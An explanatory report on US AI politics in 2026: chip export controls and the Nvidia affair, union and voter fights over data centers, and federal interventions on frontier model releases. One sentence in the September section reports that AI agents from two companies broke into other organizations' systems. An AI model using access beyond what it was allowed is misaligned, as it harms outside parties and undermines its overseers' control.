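Banks introduced the Senate version in April. Its first co-sponsors included Warren and two other Democrats, along with Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). By July, senators were moving to add it and two related measures to the new defense bill. Chow (2026) called the move a new escalation in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, and Beijing objected that the measures threatened those supply chains. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Warren and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate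 rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 after reports of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect the executive of spying for China. A year earlier, the New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of chips being diverted.

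Democrats and Republicans demanded answers to different questions. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that Schumer wanted to know what Trump knew when he invited Huang to join him on a trip to China in May. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, asked whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views, since he had been "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls." John Thune, the Senate majority leader, backed an investigation but said it would be wrong to make assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump.

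The inquiries matter more for enforcement than for the debate over selling chips, because the January rule relied heavily on companies to certify that chips would not end up with the wrong users. None of this settles whether selling chips is good policy, since the strength of Sacks's argument about dependence does not depend on who else believed it.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang, days after its chairman said it did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump had called for Huang's return the day before the vote. He relayed the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump also said that Nvidia should finish investigating its compliance with export controls. Nvidia announced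 that its independent directors would complete their inquiry into the foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang, and that a new committee would oversee export compliance.

### A stricter rule from the administration

Three days after Huang resigned, BIS released a rule restricting remote access to chips. Chinese companies that cannot import a chip can still rent time on it in a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin in January 2026 to give Commerce clear authority over such rentals, but the Senate had not passed it. BIS instead used its existing authority over the chips themselves. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 H200s.

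The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days to continue. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable," which suggests that companies may challenge them.

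In its announcement, BIS (2026) made the unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Congress was questioning Commerce's handling of chip exports at the time, so the White House may have wanted to show that other officials were in charge. But the administration did not side with the hawks on every control. A week earlier, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) had kept another rule on hold until January 10, 2027. That rule, which Trump first suspended during trade talks with Beijing, would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

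### The defense bill in December 2026

Huang answered questions from House committees in private on December 1 and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In his prepared testimony, he said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and asked how Huang could now claim to be in favor.

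Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiators needed his consent because his committee oversees export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes his approval as the last one required, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills.

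| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Dropped from the defense bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months; let Congress review other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to include it |
| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to include it |
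| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines | Leaders agreed to include it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control rented computing power | Passed the House; similar language added to OVERWATCH |

The MATCH Act addresses the strongest argument for selling AI chips to China, which is that denying them drives China to make its own. To do so, China needs foreign machines, mainly from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. Much of the cost would fall on an ally's company, because ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

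The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling, which Huang acknowledged at the hearing. Nvidia had long resisted building controls into its chips, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers and make foreign buyers distrust American products. Beijing gave that argument some support in 2025 when it summoned the company over suspected tracking features in the H20. By November 30, 2026, Nvidia had moved closer to the position of the bill's supporters, promising to require many foreign cloud customers to use software that can track its processors for government audits. The announcement came just before Huang's testimony (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

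Some conservatives still wanted the chip measures out of the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for a bill that would not harm the American chip industry. But Nvidia had less business in China to protect than a year before. It had stopped selling licensed H200s there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

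Public opinion also favored the hawks. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, IANS reported.

The White House has less reason to fight the 18-month ban than it had to fight the GAIN AI Act, because the administration already forbids Blackwell exports. Banks's office described the ban as writing Trump's own policy into law. The president loses more from the 30-day review, which would make it harder for him to offer Beijing future sales in trade talks. Trump could veto the whole defense bill, but Congress overrode him when he tried that at the end of his first term. Marketplace suggested that he might have to bargain. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and negotiators could still remove the chip measures, as they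 had removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

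## Data centers and jobs: how unions, progressives and conservatives divided

Most of the chips Nvidia sells go into data centers. Ordinary Americans will never have a say over export licenses, but they can fight a data center in their own town. They can force a referendum on the zoning, write a ban into the town charter or recall the officials who backed the project, and in 2026 voters did all three. The fight divided unions from one another and set several governors against some of their own voters.

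### What a data center brings a town

Saline Township is a farming community of a little over 2,000 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025 a developer, Related Digital, proposed building a data center there for OpenAI and Oracle at a cost of about $7 billion. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, welcomed it and promised 2,500 union construction jobs and about 450 permanent jobs on the site. That is roughly one permanent job for every $15 million spent, because a small staff can maintain many computers. At full load the site would draw 1.4 gigawatts, about as much as a million American homes.

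When the township board refused to rezone the farmland, the developer sued. The board settled within weeks, allowing the project in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes. Michigan's taxpayers also contribute through a law Whitmer signed in January 2025, which exempts large data centers from sales tax on their equipment.

People far from the site may pay through their electricity bills. A utility that supplies a large data center has to buy or build more power plants and lines, and it recovers the cost over decades. If the data center pays its full share for the whole period, other customers can benefit, because it also helps pay for the existing grid. If it closes early or uses less power than the utility planned for, the other customers pay the rest. Michigan regulators approved the power contract for Saline Township in December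 2025, after the utility, DTE, said the terms protected its other customers. Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, objected that DTE had blacked out much of the contract and that regulators had not held a full hearing.

Water use depends on the cooling system. Some systems evaporate large amounts of water, while others recirculate it and generally need more electricity.

Unions disagree about how data centers affect tax revenue. AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers, argued in a convention resolution, *Data Centers* (2026), that subsidies are unnecessary and cost governments more revenue than the centers bring in. Construction unions in northeastern Ohio had said in May, in the Cleveland Building Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026), that towns that block data centers "will forfeit revenue, jobs, and influence" and still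 rely on data centers built elsewhere. The revenue depends largely on local law. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes the computers in its data centers every year and funds a large part of its budget that way, while a state that exempts the equipment gives up the most valuable part of a data center it could tax.

### The split inside labor

Data centers account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, but some union locals now depend on them. An official of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data centers take up at least 40 percent of his members' working hours, Fortune (2026) reported. For the electricians' local in the Washington area, the share is at least half. Construction workers move from project to project and live on unemployment benefits when they have no next project.

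Building trades unions have therefore fought moratoriums on building data centers. In May 2026, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban and for strong labor standards on the projects. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that besides providing skilled labor to the companies, the building trades turn out supporters at city council meetings and talk to local lawmakers where the projects are unpopular.

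In September several of these unions formalized the arrangement. The electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to campaign in seven states. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the alliance offers to work with officials on data center standards and hopes to prevent moratoriums in return.

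Nurses get little of the money spent on construction, and hospitals are already introducing AI into their work. Jamie Brown, a leader of National Nurses United, said hospital executives were using it to justify unsafe staffing levels and override nurses' judgment. Her union endorsed the national moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. The American Association of University Professors also endorsed it, but its parent union, the American Federation of Teachers, did not. Randi Weingarten, the federation's president, stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium in April, but said afterward that her union wanted safeguards and would defer to the AFL-CIO on construction.

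Union support for the moratorium is narrower than it can appear. About half a dozen union leaders appeared with Sanders that day, but only the nurses and the flight attendants explicitly backed a slowdown. The Real News Network lists the flight attendants' union as a supporter of the bill, but Bloomberg Law reported in June that the union had not formally endorsed it.

The AFL-CIO has to speak for all of these unions except the Teamsters, who left the federation in 2005. Its president, Liz Shuler, called AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). At the same event, she called the choice between construction jobs and communities a false one. Delegates to the federation's June convention demanded that companies build data centers with union labor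 and pay their share of energy and water costs, but did not ask for a moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, told reporters she opposed a moratorium because hospitals and universities need the computing too, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

The delegates agreed more easily about AI in the workplace. In the AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), they resolved to seek laws in every state against harmful uses of AI and to make employers bargain over how they introduce it. They also took up the demands of actors, musicians and other creative workers, whose pay and health insurance often depend on the sale of copyrighted work. They objected to companies training AI on that work without consent or payment, and backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital copies of people. The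 resolution passed easily partly because none of these measures threatened electricians' jobs.

Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the convention had not gone far enough. She wanted unions to discuss how AI should be built, instead of attaching labor conditions to whatever the companies decided to do.

AFSCME went further than the federation two months later. Its delegates told local affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums, to allow time to study the effects. But they also asked for prevailing wages, local hiring and apprenticeships on any data center that is built, which the building trades also want. Unions could therefore agree on the terms of construction, though not on whether to build.

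Ginny Hogan argued in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) that the public's hostility to AI gives construction unions bargaining power. Companies that need political allies may concede job protections or a share of the profits in return for the unions' support. But the unions have this power only while they could plausibly refuse to help, and those in the alliance have already committed.

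### Drivers, layoffs and the 100 million jobs

The Teamsters have a more direct conflict with AI companies, because a driverless truck replaces a union member. They want the law to require a human "safety operator" in every autonomous truck and robotaxi. California's legislature passed such a requirement for heavy trucks in 2023 and again in 2024, the second time with strong support from both parties, according to the Teamsters (2024). Newsom vetoed both bills. When California's motor vehicle department issued rules allowing heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, the Teamsters (2026) called the decision reckless and threatened to sue.

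The union has done better at stopping bills. Groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO helped block proposals favorable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states in 2026, including New York, Virginia and Oregon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). They appealed to legislators worried about jobs, road safety and local control. This is the same kind of parallel opposition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, and it works best where driverless companies still need the legislature's permission.

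The companies' best reply is that human drivers kill and injure many people, so once a machine drives better than they do, a rule that protects their jobs leads to more deaths. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, also considers trucking dangerous and bad for drivers' health. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, answered that people get to decide how to use the technology, and that robotaxis exist to get rid of the driver at the public's expense. Better safety records weaken Finn's claim about the danger to the public, but they don't help drivers who lose their income.

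In November 2025, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the job-loss proposal that most clearly crossed party lines in Congress, a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how AI had affected their workforces. The Labor Department would publish the results. According to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2025), from Warner's office, the reports would cover layoffs and other displacement, and Warner also wanted to know which workers were being retrained and where new jobs were appearing. Hawley said experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years, a range that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested that spring.

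The two senators could sponsor this bill without agreeing on what to do about job losses. Someone who thinks the fear of losses is exaggerated could also support it, since the figures might confirm that view. Honest figures would be hard to get, however. A company that lays people off after buying AI software and losing a big customer can blame either, and executives may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or play it down to avoid a scandal.

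A month earlier, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee had warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, or about six in ten. They estimated losses of 89 percent among fast food and counter workers, 64 percent among accountants and 47 percent among truck drivers, according to Sullivan (2025). Sanders promoted the report with an opinion article for Fox News, whose audience is mostly conservative.

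According to OnLabor, a labor law blog, the staff produced the estimate by giving ChatGPT catalogued descriptions of occupations and asking how much displacement to expect. OnLabor added that opinions about AI's effect on employment vary widely. A language model can judge from such descriptions whether software might do the tasks, but the descriptions don't show whether employers would find the software cheap and reliable enough to use, whether customers would accept it, or how many new jobs would appear elsewhere.

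Economists had argued over similar estimates before. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Three years later researchers working for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, looked at the different tasks within each job and put the figure at 9 percent. Such estimates depend heavily on method, and asking a chatbot makes the method harder to check. Days before Sanders's report appeared, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the overall labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, but much more capable models have come out since that finding. The 100 million figure is best read as a rough guess at what AI might become able to do, and the report gives little reason to expect that many layoffs.

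Worry about AI's effect on work has also connected unions with the AI safety camp. In spring 2026, 40 organizations led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups wrote to Congress asking it to put workers at the center of any federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the event where Sanders and Bannon spoke, signed after the letter was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*.

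### Democratic governors and the moratorium

Companies need more computing power to train larger models, so the national pause that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would give companies a strong reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight. It would also prevent a developer refused by one state from moving to another. The case against the pause is that Congress might take years to pass the law that would end it, and in the meantime construction workers would lose jobs and companies might build abroad.

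Democratic governors are accountable for jobs and tax revenue in their states, and several competed for data center projects. Whitmer backed the Saline Township data center and the tax exemption. In June 2025 Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon. Fourteen months later he signed an executive order tightening the rules for developers, so he is now somewhere between the governors who seek data centers and the progressives who want to stop them.

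Kathy Hochul moved furthest, making New York the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers with a one-year executive order. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted a three-year moratorium, worked with Hochul on the pause, then toured the state to push for an extension and a separate bill on data center development. Her tour included Republican and closely divided areas upstate. Axios reported that one environmental group there complained that small rural towns lacked the staff to deal with large developers. A White House official accused Democrats of weakening the country against China and said Hochul should adopt Trump's energy policies if she wanted lower costs.

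Hochul's pause is a compromise between the two wings of her party. It gives progressives a halt without committing her to a permanent policy. If she lets it expire, she will have to say what rules should replace it, and she and Gonzalez had not agreed on them.

### Republicans against their president

Trump wrote in August that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor." Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana aimed his argument at the populist right, arguing that activists had already destroyed the timber mills, mines and factories that gave people without degrees a middle-class living, and were now targeting data centers. Joe Lonsdale, an investor on the tech right, lumped opponents together as the "BBC," for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Jerusalem Post.

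Some of the Republicans who disagreed with Trump were hard to dismiss as radicals. In December 2025, Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers and barring utilities from charging residents for them. Hawley had also become increasingly critical of AI, and both men are possible presidential candidates in 2028. Texas governor Greg Abbott promoted data centers enthusiastically until the backlash, then halted approvals of new ones in August 2026 and said the companies had "dug their own grave." He still lost in November to a Democrat who had campaigned on a moratorium.

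Humans First, which calls itself a grassroots conservative organization, tried to organize this discontent. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a longtime figure in the Tea Party, the movement against government spending that reshaped the Republican Party after 2009. Conservative outlets disowned the group. Critics called it "astroturf," an imitation of a popular movement, and said it was aligned with the left, citing liberals who brought anti-Trump signs to its data center protests.

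Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that Trump's movement had grown by converting people, and that he and his colleagues had supported the president from the beginning. Barron campaigned for Trump in 2016. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking for government testing of powerful AI models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. The signatures show that the group has support among conservative activists, but indicate little about who funds it or how many ordinary members it has. People close to the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House.

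The discontent the group claimed to represent was real, whatever the group's own standing. In an NBC News exit poll on November 3, 2026, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, a majority too large to come from one party.

### Forty votes out of 41

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry on 40. The table sorts the measures the same way as *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections.

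| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning limits | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Opposed data centers in advisory votes | 2 | Illinois |
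| Rejected advisory statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected rezoning for a data center | 4 | Ohio |
| Refused to open a site to data centers | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected a village's terms with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected an extra review of projects, the industry's one win | 1 | North Dakota |

Other election reporting supports the count. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, gives the same total, with 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, also reports 21 for Ohio and names the same exception, the small town of Harwood, North Dakota. But Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three because she treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. The 40 results come from fewer than 40 towns, since Wilmington, Ohio, voted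 on four plots of land for one proposed $6 billion project.

Nine of the 40 were advisory and changed no law. Some of the others came after construction had begun. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 80 percent of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban that organizers hope will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The ban probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already going up nearby, according to the same article. Rogelberg also describes the vote in Ashville, Ohio, as blocking a campus that was already under construction. According to Ballotpedia, voters there threw out a resolution that guided the village's negotiations with the developer, and it is less clear that this stops construction.

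Measures reached the ballot mostly where a project was pending and residents were angry enough to organize, so the 40-to-1 record overstates how one-sided opinion is elsewhere. Still, polls also show widespread opposition. Besides the exit poll, a Gallup survey published in May found about 70 percent of Americans against data centers in their area, and an October poll by Bowling Green State University found 71 percent of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban.

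Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. The recall will probably influence officials in other towns more than the wording of any measure. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of the capacity planned nationwide, according to Stanciuc.

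These votes are the clearest case so far of people from both parties enacting something together on AI. Trenton's ban could not have received 80 percent of the vote without many Republicans, since Trump easily won the surrounding county in 2024. The voters met the tests for a governing coalition by endorsing a common text and making it law. But most of the measures only forbid something, and neighbors can agree to keep a data center out without agreeing on anything else about AI. Voters' reasons also varied. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers.

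The results put more pressure on the construction unions. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), a week after the election, Stephen Lerner, a veteran organizer who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, called on the labor movement to join the opposition. The American Infrastructure Alliance is counting on voters to accept data centers on better terms. Its poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of people viewed them unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but opinion reversed when the centers came with promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The poll is weak evidence because the industry and its partners commissioned it, and particularly because it asked people to assume that companies would keep their promises.

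A vote in the village of Perry, Ohio, offers some support for this. More than 87 percent of voters approved a measure that requires developers seeking tax breaks to give the village financial guarantees, but does not ban data centers. Residents of Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December on an outright ban.

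## Federal control of the most capable models in 2026

A town can refuse a data center, but it has no control over the models companies train there. At the start of 2026, the federal government also had little control over them, and Trump had promised to keep it that way. Within hours of returning to office, he rescinded a Biden order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). But by the summer of 2026, his officials had forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a release.

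### The June order

Officials became more worried in April, when Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. In May, Trump refused to sign a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with such models before their wider release. On June 2 he signed one that allows up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies only one other notable difference between the two versions.

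The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as the law firm King & Spalding described it.

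Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using its section on frontier models to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In a social media post that King & Spalding quoted, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all and said such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a cybersecurity measure, and most of the text supports that. Defenders who get a powerful model a few weeks before everyone else can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

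The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with a security risk it could no longer ignore. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* disputes that the order was a change of direction, arguing that Trump was governing as he usually does, through broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. Events ten days later gave that reading more support.

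### How Commerce withdrew two models

On the afternoon of June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The order applied to people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

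Commerce was using the kind of power it uses to license chip sales. That law is a poor fit for AI models, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but BIS has said that potential access alone does not, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was supposed to come from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

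Anthropic called the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in the model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted Congress to set the process in law, according to Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

Others doubted that security was the real reason. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over limits on military use of its models, and the administration was fighting in court to designate the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials may have wanted to punish a company they disliked. The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against that explanation, though OpenAI received only a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

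Late in June, officials let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted all the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported. In the post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks," the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW.

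### Was the framework voluntary?

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited release. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Twelve days later, the administration cleared a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these events amount to licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. In his hypothetical example, officials name the Republican National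 Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. If that happened, outsiders would have trouble finding out.

Some on the right made the same diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Some in the technology industry who had counted on Trump's promises of a hands-off approach wanted to return to regulation like Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies can plan for a burdensome rule more easily than for an unexpected government letter.

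The administration can answer that a license is a legal permission, and that a developer outside the program breaks no law by releasing a model. It can add that it held back each company for less than three weeks, over a danger Congress had not addressed. The evidence for licensing in practice comes mostly from those two cases, but they showed every other developer that Commerce could withdraw a model after release, which makes a request before release hard to refuse.

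Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, advocates from several groups asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with other governments.

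### The September warnings

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

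Both companies had already disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, so the warnings did not sound purely theoretical. Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier," and leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company also called for a slowdown. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

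The main effect in Congress was to revive bills that members had already written. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on theirs, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a Senate committee on AI with the power to compel testimony.

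Trump responded by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. David Sacks told the developers that if they thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and wanted a summit before any legislation. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution."

### The White House Accord

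On September 29, Trump and technology executives held a White House meeting similar to the summit Johnson had wanted and signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told agencies to use "super intelligence" as the name for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

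The companies also promised to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and to have auditors check whether models work as their designers intended, which leaves the companies to decide what the models should do. Trump likened the document to a constitution and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

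No court can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding." Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Both readings fit the text, which mentions future "laws or regulations" without committing anyone to them. On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

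Trump trusted the companies in the Accord but overruled them in the June interventions. The administration considers the two compatible. It will step in when officials see a specific threat to security, but it does not want general rules that bind every developer in advance. Its critics object to this combination because companies cannot know beforehand what will make officials step in.

### Same danger, different remedies

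In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The term "safety guardrails" could cover almost every AI proposal in Washington.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
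| White House Accord | Keep voluntary promises on controls and audits | The developer | Trump, Sacks, six companies |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Enter a federal testing program before release | The government, if the developer refused to take part | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| Approval before release | Pass government testing and vetting | Federal officials | A group led by Steve Bannon |
| Pause and ban | Halt advanced development; never build superintelligence | Nobody could approve one | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |
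| Anthropic's draft bill | Submit to outside evaluation | A court, at the government's request | Anthropic |
| Senate leaders' talks | Test for catastrophic risks and report them | The government, in some cases | John Thune, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz |

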